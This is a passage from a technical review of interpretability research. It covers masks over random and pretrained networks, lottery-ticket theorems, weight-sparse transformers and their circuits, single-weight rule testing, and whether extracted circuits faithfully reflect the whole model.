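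Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, asked why it helps to set the removed weights to zero. When they froze those weights at their random starting values instead, the networks usually learned less well. They argue that a weight that ends up small was often shrinking during training, so setting it to zero moves it further in the same direction. To test this, they zeroed only the removed weights that had moved towards zero and left the rest at their starting values. The networks did at least as well as when all the removed weights were zeroed. Zeroing the weights that had moved away from zero made the networks clearly worse. They conclude that masking is itself a way of training.

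A mask alone can improve an untrained network. Applying a mask from a trained network to the same network's random starting weights raised accuracy on handwritten digits from about 10%, the level of guessing, to nearly 40%. A stricter mask, which kept only large weights whose sign had not changed during training, raised it to about 80%. A mask that lifts an untrained network's accuracy above chance is called a supermask.

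They then froze the random weights and trained the mask by gradient descent, using a probability of keeping each weight. The table gives accuracy in percent. The photographs come from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. The number of layers refers to convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. "Rescaled" means that the weights in each layer are scaled up as the mask removes more of them, to make up for the lost connections.

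| Network | Mask from a rule | Learned mask | Learned mask, rescaled | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 79.3 | 95.3 | 97.8 | 97.7 |
| Photographs, 2 layers | 22.3 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| Photographs, 4 layers | 23.7 | 65.4 | 71.7 | 75.4 |
| Photographs, 6 layers | 24.0 | 65.3 | 76.3 | 78.3 |

With rescaling, the learned mask comes within about four points of ordinary training in every row. The masks for the two deeper photograph networks overfitted, so Zhou and colleagues had to stop training them early. Masks, like weights, can evidently fit the peculiarities of their training examples.

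Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, got much better results by dropping the random draws. Their algorithm, edge-popup, gives each weight a score and keeps a fixed share of the weights in each layer, those with the highest scores. On ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, they found a subnetwork of a random Wide ResNet-50 that matched the accuracy of a trained ResNet-34, a smaller network of the same family, with fewer weights. They trained no weights, not even in the first or last layer. The gap between the subnetworks and normally trained networks narrowed as the random networks became wider and deeper.

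Edge-popup is nearly the same algorithm as H-MFT. Both use the same substitute gradient and rank scores by absolute value. The method that adapts a language model by deleting a few weights can therefore also build an image classifier from random weights, if it can delete many more.

### Random transformers that translate

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, tried this with translation. Their model had six layers for reading a sentence and six for writing its translation. They reused a single layer's random weights at every depth and trained a separate mask for each use. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches the wording of a human one. IWSLT14 is a smaller German-to-English test and WMT14 a larger English-to-German one.

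| Model | IWSLT14 | WMT14 |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random, masked | 29.45 | 17.29 |
| Trained word representations, random layers masked | 30.95 | 20.35 |
| The same, with layers twice as wide | 34.14 | 25.24 |
| Ordinary trained transformer | 34.66 | 27.51 |

Shen and colleagues emphasise the third row, where the masked models reach 98% and 92% of the trained models' scores. However, those models are not fully random, because their word representations come from trained models. For IWSLT14, the researchers first trained a full wide model to obtain them. The first row is the cleaner result. Its models reach 85% and 63% of the trained scores, which is still remarkable given that their weights were never trained on German or English.

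The masks worked best when they kept about half the weights, and worst when they kept nearly all or nearly none. Shen and colleagues point out that keeping half gives the largest number of possible masks. This dependence on the fraction of weights kept limits how far the random-weight results apply to Mask Fine-Tuning. A mask that removes only 0.05% of a random transformer's weights leaves it practically unchanged, so it still will not translate.

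The results are more troubling for masks that remove a large share of a model, such as those of Kumon and Yanaka, which kept 50–70% of the weights in most layers. Masks in that range can produce translation ability even from random weights, so it is more likely that mask training created much of the subnetwork's advantage over the whole model.

### Why large random networks contain good subnetworks

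Ramanujan and colleagues give an informal argument. Suppose a randomly chosen subnetwork has some tiny probability q of doing the task well. If there are S subnetworks and one treats them as independent, the probability that none of them works is

$$(1-q)^S.$$

If each subnetwork of a random network independently has a one-in-a-million chance of performing well, the chance that none of ten million subnetworks does is only about 0.00005. A network with 100 weights has about 10³⁰ subnetworks, and real networks have millions of weights. Subnetworks overlap, so they aren't really independent, but mathematicians have since proved without assuming independence that a large enough random network very likely contains a subnetwork that performs well.

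The theorem is roughly that, for any target network with weights of limited size and any chosen error tolerance, a sufficiently larger random network will almost certainly contain a subnetwork whose outputs match the target's to within that tolerance. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) gave the first proof, but it required the random network to be larger by a factor that grows as a power of the target's size. *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need* (Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata, 2020) and *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020) reduced this to a factor that grows only with the logarithm of that size.

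The main idea is that a few random numbers can add up to almost anything. Suppose the target has a connection of strength 0.37, and the random network offers six routes from the same input to the same output, with strengths of

$$0.62,\quad -0.81,\quad 0.25,\quad 0.94,\quad -0.47,\quad -0.13.$$

A mask can keep any of 64 combinations of routes. Keeping the second, third and fourth gives 0.38, which misses the target by 0.01. Each additional route doubles the number of combinations. The typical error therefore shrinks exponentially as routes are added, which is why a logarithmic factor is enough.

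The argument needs several routes per connection. A mask over a single random matrix can only leave an entry at its random value or set it to zero, so most proofs use two random layers to imitate one target layer. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, noticed that attention already has this form. The query and key matrices act as a product, and so do the value and output matrices. Two masked random matrices can therefore imitate each product without any extra layers. For the query and key matrices, a suitable mask exists with probability at least 1 − ε if each head has at least

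$$n\ \ge\ C\,d\,\log\frac{8H\alpha^3d^{3/2}}{\varepsilon}$$

dimensions. Here d is the size of the input, H the number of heads, α a limit on how large the inputs are, ε the accepted error and C an unspecified constant. In a small experiment, the error fell as 0.8e^(−0.06n), so about 12 more dimensions halved it.

Otsuka and colleagues extend the result to whole transformers, but only to those without normalization layers, which rescale the numbers inside the model. Nearly all language models have these layers. The required width is also large. The heads in their GPT-2 models have about 64 dimensions for inputs of several hundred, but the theorem requires more dimensions than the input has unless C is very small. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a random model of ordinary shape contains a good language model.

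A guarantee that a mask exists also does not provide a way to find it. Otsuka and colleagues used edge-popup to train masks over random GPT-2 models on Wikipedia text. The losses approached those of trained models, especially when the random query and key weights were about 2.8 times their usual size. Masking therefore worked in models that the theorem does not cover, though they performed somewhat worse than trained models.

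### How much information a mask can store

The number of possible masks limits how much a mask can take from its training data. Choosing a share p of N weights takes about N·H(p) bits, where H is the entropy formula used earlier for the length of a masked model's description. For 0.05% of 500 million weights, roughly the size of Qwen2.5-0.5B,

$$H(0.0005)\approx 0.0062,\qquad 500{,}000{,}000\times 0.0062\approx 3.1\text{ million bits}.$$

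That is about 390 kilobytes, the size of a 65,000-word book in plain text. Each of the 250,000 deletions contributes about 12 bits because it could have been in any of a great many positions. The actual mask for Qwen2.5-0.5B covers only about 360 million weights, which reduces the total to 2.2 million bits. In principle, that is enough to record the answers to two million yes-or-no questions.

Other masks differ enormously in this respect:

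| Mask | Upper limit in bits |
|---|---|
| One value for each of BERT's 72 main matrices (Cao and colleagues) | 72 |
| 0.01% of 360 million weights in Qwen2.5-0.5B | 530,000 |
| 0.05% of the same weights | 2.2 million |
| 10% of four layers in LLaMA2-7B | About 400 million |

These are limits on what the mask could store, and a trained mask may store far less. They are most useful when they are low, because a mask of 72 bits cannot contain a grammar. A limit of 400 million bits is too high to rule that out.

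Zhang and colleagues use the same count of possible masks to argue that masks should generalize well. For a hard mask with s zeros among d weights, trained on n independent examples, they bound the gap between the loss on new examples and the loss on the training data by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln\binom{d}{s}+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

except with probability δ. Their training data contain about 1.1 million images. If each counts as one example, the bound for the 0.05% mask is about 0.83, on a loss that can only range from 0 to 1. A bound this loose does not rule out a mask that memorized a large part of its training data. It doesn't show that the mask did so either.

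### What the rise on GQA could mean

Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 5.7 on the picture test GQA before adaptation and 59.1 with 0.05% of its weights removed. The mask holds up to 2.2 million bits that came from the training data, so Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that "adapting multimodal models does not require additional information" is wrong if taken literally. But they may be right that the model already had most of the ability and something prevented the model from expressing it.

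Suppose someone asks what colour a bus is, and the model answers "The picture shows a bus at a stop" when the test expects "red". The model may have recognised the colour and still score zero. If a few connections favour long descriptions, deleting them could bring out the short answer. The mask would then have identified connections that really did get in the way, but they would affect the form of the answers more than the model's understanding of pictures.

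Some evidence supports this reading. Before mask training, the projector had already learned from about 558,000 captioned pictures, so the model had a link from images to words. The ScienceQA score also rose from far below chance to 59.4. ScienceQA is not among the listed training data, so the mask can hardly have memorized its answers. The capacity figures also support this reading. The smaller mask, which can hold at most 530,000 bits, produced 50 points of the gain on GQA, and the next 1.7 million bits added only three.

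The GQA result is less convincing because the training data include 113,018 images from that dataset. A mask could learn which answers are common for each type of question, which would raise the score even if the model made little use of the pictures. Much of the rise probably came from unblocking answers, but these results can't be used to separate that part from what the mask learned.

Several experiments could separate them. The simplest is to give the unmasked model a few solved examples in its prompt, or to have people grade its answers for content. If it then scores around 50, the model already had the ability. Training a second mask with the pictures shuffled between questions would show how much of the gain needs no vision. Another option is to allow the mask far fewer deletions. Specifying which 100 of 360 million weights to delete takes only about 2,300 bits, so if 100 deletions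 gave most of the improvement, the mask could not have stored much about GQA.

### Running the same procedure on a random model

A more general way to address the worry about mask training is to repeat the whole procedure on a network with random weights, where anything the mask achieves must come from mask training. Lepori and colleagues did this for their experiments on networks that had learned two-part rules. They trained a mask for each part of each rule on randomly initialized copies of BERT-Small and ResNet50, an image network, using the settings they had chosen for the corresponding trained models.

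In the random models too, a mask trained on one part of a rule usually left a subnetwork that did better on that part than on the other. If Lepori and colleagues had tested only the kept weights, they would have found what looked like separate modules in networks that had learned nothing.

Removing the subnetworks from ResNet50 reduced accuracy on both parts to 25%, which is chance level for four options. In BERT-Small, when the subnetwork for one part was removed, the rest of the random network often did well on that part and badly on the other, the opposite of what we would expect from separate modules. The table shows where the trained and random models differed significantly at the 5% level.

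| Model and rule | Part | Kept weights: difference? | After removal: difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, inside and touching | Inside | No | No |
| | Touching | No | No |
| ResNet50, inside and number | Inside | No | Yes |
| | Number | No | Yes |
| ResNet50, touching and number | Touching | No | Yes |
| | Number | No | No |
| BERT-Small, subject and verb | Subject | Yes | Yes |
| | Verb | Yes | Yes |
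| BERT-Small, pronoun and its noun | Pronoun | Yes | Yes |
| | Noun | No | Yes |

For the image network, the selectivity of the kept weights never distinguished a trained model from a random one. This undermines any claim based only on a subnetwork doing its own task and failing at another. The removal test distinguished trained models from random ones in seven of ten cases. Lepori and colleagues infer that their main results reflect mechanisms in the trained models.

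That inference is reasonable, but some of the seven cases are weaker than they look. For verbs, removing the subnetwork from the trained models had no clear effect in the expected direction. The comparison with the random models is still significant, apparently because those models went so far in the other direction. In ResNet50, the random models scored at chance on both parts after the removal, so their difference between the parts was about zero. Comparing a trained model with them adds little, because Lepori and colleagues had already tested the trained model's own difference against zero.

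The random models also had two disadvantages. A random ResNet50 has never learned the rule, so its accuracy was presumably close to chance even before the removal. The removal test is meant to show that a network loses a function it had, so it cannot work on a network that never had the function. The settings also favoured the trained models, because Lepori and colleagues had chosen them to maximise the effect of removal in those models. Reusing them kept the procedure the same, but an equally large search for settings on the random models would have been fairer.

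A result that passes this control depends on what the network learned, but it does not show that the mask found an existing mechanism. Trained weights contain useful parts, such as edge detectors in image models or representations of words, and a mask can combine these to do something the network never did before. Such a combination would pass the control because it would do better than anything a mask could build from random weights.

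Stable masks would not settle the question either. Lepori and colleagues compared three masks for "inside" in one trained ResNet50 and found that, within a layer, 96–99% of the weights kept by any mask were kept by all three. For "number", it was 13–52%. Both ranges are far above chance for masks of that size. But masks trained repeatedly on the same random network might also overlap, since its weights are fixed and some suit the task better than others. Measuring the overlap in random models would show how much of this agreement comes from the method.

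A fully random model would be too easy a control for Mask Fine-Tuning. A mask that can remove only 0.05% of the weights would almost certainly fail on it, which would confirm only that pretraining matters. A harder control would use a model that has useful parts but lacks the ability being tested, such as one pretrained on similar data that excludes that skill. Another would keep the trained model but train the mask on a nonsense task, which the model cannot have learned.

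## Models trained to have few connections

A mask over an ordinary language model selects from millions or billions of connections, most of which affect many kinds of text. Researchers can instead train a model to have few connections, then use a mask to find the ones needed for a task. This has produced unusually readable circuits, though only in small models and with far more computing than ordinary training takes. Researchers can also use these models to measure how often a single weight has a simple description.

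### Keeping most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues (ICML 2026) trained small transformers on Python code with a limit on the number of nonzero weights. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix, by absolute value, and set the rest to zero. Zeroed weights still received gradients, so one could return if its next update made it larger than a surviving weight. Training started with all the weights and usually reached the limit halfway through. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left.

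This procedure keeps or removes each weight based on its size, so it has no trainable scores. Gao and colleagues also tried the hard concrete method of Louizos and colleagues on a toy language task, and it gave slightly higher losses at every level of sparsity.

Limiting each neuron to a few connections discourages superposition. A channel is one position in a token's running list of numbers. An ordinary neuron reads from every channel, so the model can spread one concept over hundreds of them without adding connections. A neuron with few connections can read a concept well only if the concept occupies a few channels.

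### From a sparse model to a circuit

A model with a million nonzero weights is still too large to read, so Gao and colleagues train a mask to isolate the part that each task needs. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. Each node (a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a channel) gets a score. The mask is 1 for nodes with positive scores and 0 for the rest, which stay at their average values. The loss combines the error on the task with a penalty for each node kept.

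They train the scores with a straight-through estimator based on the slope of a sigmoid, and keep the scores between −1 and 1 to avoid the sigmoid's flat ends. At a temperature of 1, where their search for settings starts, the slope at −1 and 1 is still 79% of its maximum.

Finding small circuits took extensive tuning, with 256 mask-training runs for each combination of model and task. Results were poor in the early runs and much better in the later ones. After training, the researchers adjusted the number of nodes until the circuit just reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They also fitted a scale and a shift to the circuit's output scores. This two-number correction can't perform the task itself, but it does affect the reported loss.

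At equal pretraining loss, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models, whose weights are mostly nonzero. Setting a circuit's nodes to their average values while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on the task, so by this measure the nodes are necessary as well as sufficient.

The 16-fold figure counts connections, and part of it follows from how the models were built. A mask over nodes cannot remove a connection between two nodes that it keeps. If ten nodes feed ten others, a dense model has 100 connections between them, while a sparse one might have five. The sparse circuit is easier to read, but the comparison does not show that the sparse model needs fewer nodes. A mask over connections, like the one Bhaskar and colleagues trained, might also yield smaller circuits in the dense model.

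### Closing a quotation, connection by connection

Python code that opens a string with a double quotation mark must close it with a double one, and likewise for single marks. Given the start of a line such as `print("Circuits`, the model has to choose the matching mark. The circuit for this task has nine connections, which Gao and colleagues show in full:

1. Channel 207 feeds neuron 863, which responds to a double quotation mark.
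2. Channel 205 feeds neuron 2790, which responds to a single one.
3. Neuron 863 writes to channel 985.
4. Neuron 2790 writes to channel 985 with the same sign, so this channel is positive after either kind of mark.
5. Neuron 863 writes to channel 460.
6. Neuron 2790 writes to channel 460 with the opposite sign, so this channel is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
7. Channel 985 feeds the key of an attention head in layer 10.
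8. Channel 460 feeds the value of the same head.
9. The head writes the value it has copied to channel 83, from which the model computes the scores for the closing mark.

An attention head reads mostly from the tokens whose keys best match the current token's query. In this circuit the query is practically constant, so the keys determine where the head reads. Suppose the opening mark gets a match of 8 and ten other tokens get 0. The opening mark then receives

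$$\frac{e^8}{e^8+10}\approx 99.7\%$$

of the head's attention. If channel 460 is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head delivers 0.997 or −0.997 to the end of the string, however many words lie in between.

Gao and colleagues tested the claim about the query by replacing the query with a constant on ordinary training text. This raised the loss less than a fifth as much as setting the query to zero did.

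OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a short account of the same work, says that deleting these few connections makes the model fail. The circuit is about as complete an explanation as anyone has given for a behaviour in a trained language model, but the behaviour is very simple. The two neurons, the query-key channel and the value channel have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 presumably matter for other text, and in such text some of the circuit's nodes respond to more than quotation marks.

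### A circuit that predicts mistakes

In another task, the model must close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. According to Gao and colleagues, one attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold.

An average is an unreliable count of open brackets because it also depends on the number of tokens. Two open brackets among ten tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among ten. The model should therefore close long nested lists with too few brackets, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make it close a flat list with too many. The unpruned model made both mistakes, and dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

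These predictions are better evidence than the circuit's own score because they concern the whole model and involve inputs unlike those used to train the mask. However, the explanation is less complete than the one for quotation marks. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and it leaves out 59 nodes with another 1,217 connections. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day interpreting each by hand. They doubt that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without examples of the task.

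### Capability, scale and cost

For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting text. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights predicted text better and also had smaller circuits. It has more possible places for the same number of connections, and fewer connections per neuron.

The models in this comparison had at most 14.8 million nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues say that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult, and a survey from a year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also calls this an open problem.

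Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of the difference comes from hardware, because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and they can't skip a block just because some of its numbers are zero. On one common processor, the circuits for block multiplication are about 16 times as fast as the rest of the chip. Better software could narrow the gap between sparse and dense models, but Gao and colleagues don't expect it to close, so they think training the most capable models this way is infeasible.

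### Bridges to dense models

Sparse models could also be used, with less compute, to explain existing dense models. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a frozen dense model, with a "bridge" before every attention layer and every MLP. One half of each bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other half converts them back. Training penalizes errors in these conversions. It also runs hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other, and penalizes differences between their predictions and the dense model's.

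The bridges make it possible to edit the dense model through a readable channel in the sparse one. If δ is the desired change in that channel and r is the corresponding row of the bridge, the edit to the dense model is

$$\Delta h_{\text{dense}}=\alpha\,\delta\,r,$$

where α sets the strength, from 0 to 1. In a pair of four-layer models, Gao and colleagues took a string that opened with a double mark and changed the sparse channel for quotation type to its value for a single mark. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit, meant to make the model treat `return True` as `while True`, raised the probability of a colon, though less steeply.

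These edits suggest that the bridges find directions in the dense model that carry the relevant information, but they don't show that the dense model computes it through the same connections as the sparse model. Two models could both represent the type of quotation mark but compute it differently, and the bridge would still translate between them.

Some evidence suggests that dense and weight-sparse models are wired differently. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and weight-sparse versions of one transformer to predict steps in simple logical proofs. They compared circuits from the dense version with those from one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The overlap between groups of connections was low, sometimes close to chance. The two versions appeared to share many attention heads, but this overlap fell sharply when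 Sheng and Fu broke ties between equally ranked heads at random.

Separately trained dense models can also differ a lot, so some of the mismatch may be unrelated to sparsity. The mismatch still means that one can't assume a circuit found in a sparse model also exists in a dense one.

### Testing one weight at a time

A circuit describes what a weight does for one task, but the same weight may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested single weights on samples of each model's whole range of text. Their method has four steps:

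1. They set the weight to zero and record how much the model's prediction changes at every token.
2. They collect the places that account for 90% of the total change, with eight tokens of context on each side.
3. A language model writes 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. Each is a short Python function that returns true or false at every token.
4. They score the rules and keep the best one.

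To score a rule f, they remove the weight everywhere except where f is true. They then do the reverse, removing it only where f is true. Let L₀ be the model's normal loss, L∅ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, L_f the loss with the weight present only where the rule is true, and L_¬f the loss with it present only where the rule is false. Then

$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0},\qquad \text{inverse}=1-\frac{L_{\neg f}-L_0}{L_\varnothing-L_0},$$

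$$\text{score}=\min(\text{recovery},\ 1-\text{inverse}).$$

A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0, because the weight is needed only where the rule is true. A rule that is always true would have a recovery of 1 without explaining anything, so rules that apply to more than half of all tokens are rejected. A rule that picks a random share p of the tokens recovers about p of the effect and leaves 1 − p for the inverse, which gives a score of p. Guessing therefore scores at most about 0.5, while a weight needs 0.75 to pass.

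One weight in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues connects channel 690 to neuron 1203 in layer 6. Removing it raises the average loss by 0.00042. The best rule is that the current token is "import" or "from", two words that Python uses to load other code. The model's normal loss on this kind of text is about 2.34, so the calculation looks like this:

| Weight present | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
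| Everywhere | 2.34000 | |
| Nowhere | 2.34042 | |
| Only at "import" and "from" | 2.34000 | Recovery 1 |
| Everywhere except "import" and "from" | 2.34042 | Inverse 0 |

The score is 1. The effect looks tiny because the loss is an average over all tokens. If these words made up one token in 100, the loss at each of them would rise by 0.042.

In the quotation circuit, the weights in the first two connections scored 0.99 and 0.98, and their rules were about double and single quotation marks. Two quite different methods therefore give nearly the same reading of these weights. Two other weights that feed the same neurons scored 0.00 and 0.34.

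### How many weights have a short description

A rule written by the language model could fit one sample of text by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested each chosen rule again on ten fresh samples. The "robust" rate counts a weight only if its average score across those samples passes the threshold and is reliably above what an uninformative rule would get. Two of the four models come from Drori, who has questioned whether circuits in weight-sparse models are faithful. The table gives percentages of the nonzero weights sampled, all from MLP layers.

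| Model | Zero weights | Passed on the original text | Passed on one new sample | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | About 99% | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | About 98% | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | Almost none | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | Almost none | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The most informative comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and were trained on the same simple stories. The share of readable weights is about six times as large in the sparse model as in the other. Comparing Pythia-70m with the model of Gao and colleagues is less informative because they differ in more than sparsity. Pythia-70m was trained on varied internet text, while the other model was trained only on code.

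One dense weight from Pythia passed the first test. Its best rule was that the current token is one of five punctuation marks, including a comma and a curly bracket. The recovery was 0.79 and the inverse 0.19, for a score of 0.79. Nearly all the Pythia weights that passed on the original text failed the robust test, so most of their rules described the sample more than the weight.

Part of the gap may come from measurement noise, because most single weights in dense models have very small effects, which are harder to describe reliably. None of the sampled Pythia weights raised the loss by 0.0001 or more, while about a quarter of the sparse models' weights with effects that large were robustly readable. But the sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

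Using a different language model to write the rules changed the pass rate by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. The kind of rule also mattered for one weight, which makes the model less likely to close a string too early. It scored −0.98 when the rules could mention only the current token and 0.83 when they could look back eight tokens.

A neuron can also be hard to summarise even when its individual weights are readable. One neuron in Drori's sparse model seems to detect verbs of speech such as "whispered". It has 86 nonzero input weights, of which 66 had effects too small to analyse. Of the other 20, six respond to verbs of speech, three to verbs such as "thought", seven to punctuation, and the rest to more specific words. Several of these weights lower the neuron's activation, so "speech-verb detector" is an incomplete description of it.

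Limiting the number of active neurons, like setting weights to zero, can make a model's parts easier to interpret. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) let only eight neurons per layer be active at a time. Machine-written descriptions predicted a neuron's activity with 87% accuracy in this model, compared with 61% in a dense model with the same loss.

### Fine-tuning an existing model towards sparse attention

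Instead of training a sparse model from scratch, one can fine-tune a finished model until it uses fewer connections. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this for attention, where a connection is a link from one token to another within a head. Each link gets a random gate,

$$A_{ij}\sim\text{Bernoulli}\bigl(\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)\bigr),$$

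which is 1 with the probability in brackets and 0 otherwise. Here q_i is the query of the token doing the reading and k_j the key of the token it might read from. If their product is 3, the link is open 95% of the time, and if it is −4, less than 2% of the time. The gate multiplies the ordinary attention weight, so a closed link passes on no information at all.

Training reduces the expected number of open links, on the condition that the prediction loss stays below a limit τ:

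$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i,j}\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal L\le\tau,$$

with the sum taken over every layer. As in the method of De Cao and colleagues, an adjustable multiplier enforces the limit.

| Model | Original loss | Limit | Final loss | Links still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.24 | 2.29 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

GPT-2 read 64 tokens at a time in this experiment, so 0.22% means fewer than ten open links per head on average. Performance drops slightly, with OLMo's final loss corresponding to a perplexity about 5% higher than before. Training took about two weeks, on one processor for GPT-2 and on eight for OLMo, which is little compute compared with training a weight-sparse model of that size.

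Draye and colleagues then looked for the fewest heads that accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. When GPT-2 continued a repeated string of letters, the sparse version needed nine heads and the original needed 61. Each of the nine mostly attended to a single token a fixed distance back, as expected of a head that copies. Across all the tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

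The reduction in heads is more informative than the reduction in links, because a model with over 99% of its links closed will almost inevitably have circuits with fewer links. However, when the researchers ranked heads by their average importance over a whole task, the sparse GPT-2 needed more heads than the original to name a later year. They suspect that the sparse model uses different heads for different examples of the same task.

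The gates in this method depend on the input, and the weights stay dense, including those in the matrices that compute queries, keys and values. A single weight should therefore be no easier to describe than before. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so although the fine-tuned GPT-2 uses the nine heads to copy letters, the original may have copied them differently.

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) shrinks the circuit for one chosen behaviour by alternately cutting connections between components and training a small LoRA correction to restore the model's original predictions. Over four behaviours and eight models, the circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those from the strongest published method for frozen models. The same search without training the correction gave larger circuits in 29 of 32 cases, so the small circuits are largely a product of the training. At least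 some of the original mechanism survived, since 17 of the 24 attention heads that remained for the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name already had a documented role in GPT-2.

Another option is to rewrite a dense model's matrices while leaving its behaviour nearly unchanged. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones, W ≈ AB. The numbers passed from one factor to the other act as new units, each connected to a few inputs and a few outputs. Circuits of these units needed fewer connections than circuits from other methods that approximated the model equally well. A mask over these units would select parts with few connections, which a mask over the entries of W cannot do.

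### What this means for masks over dense models

The quotation circuit is readable mainly because the model's training had already removed nearly all its connections before the mask was trained, so each node the mask selected had only a few. In a dense model with 2,048 channels, a single MLP neuron has 4,096 connections. Even if a mask picked the right two neurons, a reader would still have over 8,000 connections to explain.

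Masks over single weights have a different problem, which is that most of the weights they pick out may not be interpretable. The hard mask that Zhang and colleagues trained on Qwen2.5-0.5B deletes about 180,000 weights. If 0.4% of them had a robust short description, as in Pythia-70m, about 720 would be interpretable. The share could well be higher, because the mask doesn't choose weights at random and Qwen is a different model, but it would have to be many times higher for most of the deleted weights to be interpretable.

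A list of weights can be correct even if people can't interpret it. Suppose 1,000 weights together cause the overlong answer in the earlier bus example, and a mask correctly deletes them. Each weight may also slightly affect commas, dates and French verbs, so a description of when that weight matters would mention all of these and might omit answer length. Examining the weights one at a time would never reveal that, as a group, they make the answer too long.

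The recovery and inverse scores could test such an explanation directly, because their formulas also work when more than one weight is removed. One could remove all the weights that a mask deletes, write a rule for when the group matters, and restore the group only where the rule is true. Scoring the masked weights one by one, and comparing them with unmasked weights of similar size from the same layers, would also show whether mask training tends to select the few dense weights that have a short description.

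## Whether the masked model computes as the whole model does

A circuit can be small, readable and accurate at its task but still reach its answers differently from the model it came from. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) found several cases of this after repeating the work of Gao and colleagues on models trained to have few connections. Some researchers think the way to avoid such circuits is to remove the rest of the model in many partial combinations rather than all at once.

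### Repeating the sparse-circuit experiments

Drori trained dense and weight-sparse transformers on simple artificial stories, then trained masks over their nodes for three tasks:

- **Pronouns.** After a prompt such as "when rita was at the store,", the model has to continue with "she". The names were five male and five female ones that are common in the stories.
- **Two names.** After "when leo was at the store, mia urged", the model has to continue with "him", which matches the first name. In the prompts used to train the mask, the two names always had opposite genders.
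- **Question marks.** The model has to end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark. Drori used only sentences on which the dense model was already fairly confident and correct.

The main result mostly held up. At equal task loss, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on the first two tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked readable. In one circuit for the two-name task, some channels respond to male names and others to female names. An attention head copies their values mainly from the start of the prompt, where the first name is, which lowers the score of "him" if that name is female.

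Gao and colleagues hold removed nodes at their average values, while Drori set them to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later suspected that averages would have been more faithful, though the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have needed about 100 more nodes. The circuits of Gao and colleagues may therefore have milder versions of the problems below.

### What the circuits got wrong

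Drori changed the pronoun task so that the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The stories don't follow this rule, yet mask training found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the correct word a probability of about 95%. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. This difference is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still a small circuit, and it appears to explain an ability that the model does not have. The result is less extreme than extracting an ability from random weights, because the model could presumably already tell male names from female ones, so the mask only had to connect that distinction to two arbitrary words.

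Another circuit, for the pronoun task, left out a step that the whole model relies on. When the whole model predicts the pronoun, one attention head attends strongly to the name. The circuit kept none of the nodes that compute where this head attends, so the head spread its attention evenly over all the tokens. The circuit still worked because the mask had kept only value channels that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so averaging over the whole prompt picked up very little besides the name. The whole model couldn't rely on even attention, because its head also carries values from the other words.

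Some nodes also changed their roles once the rest of the model was gone:

| Node | In the circuit | In the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, node 1651 | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Layer 1, attention output 244 | At the last token, positive if the first name is female and negative if it is male | At the last token, unaffected by the first name |
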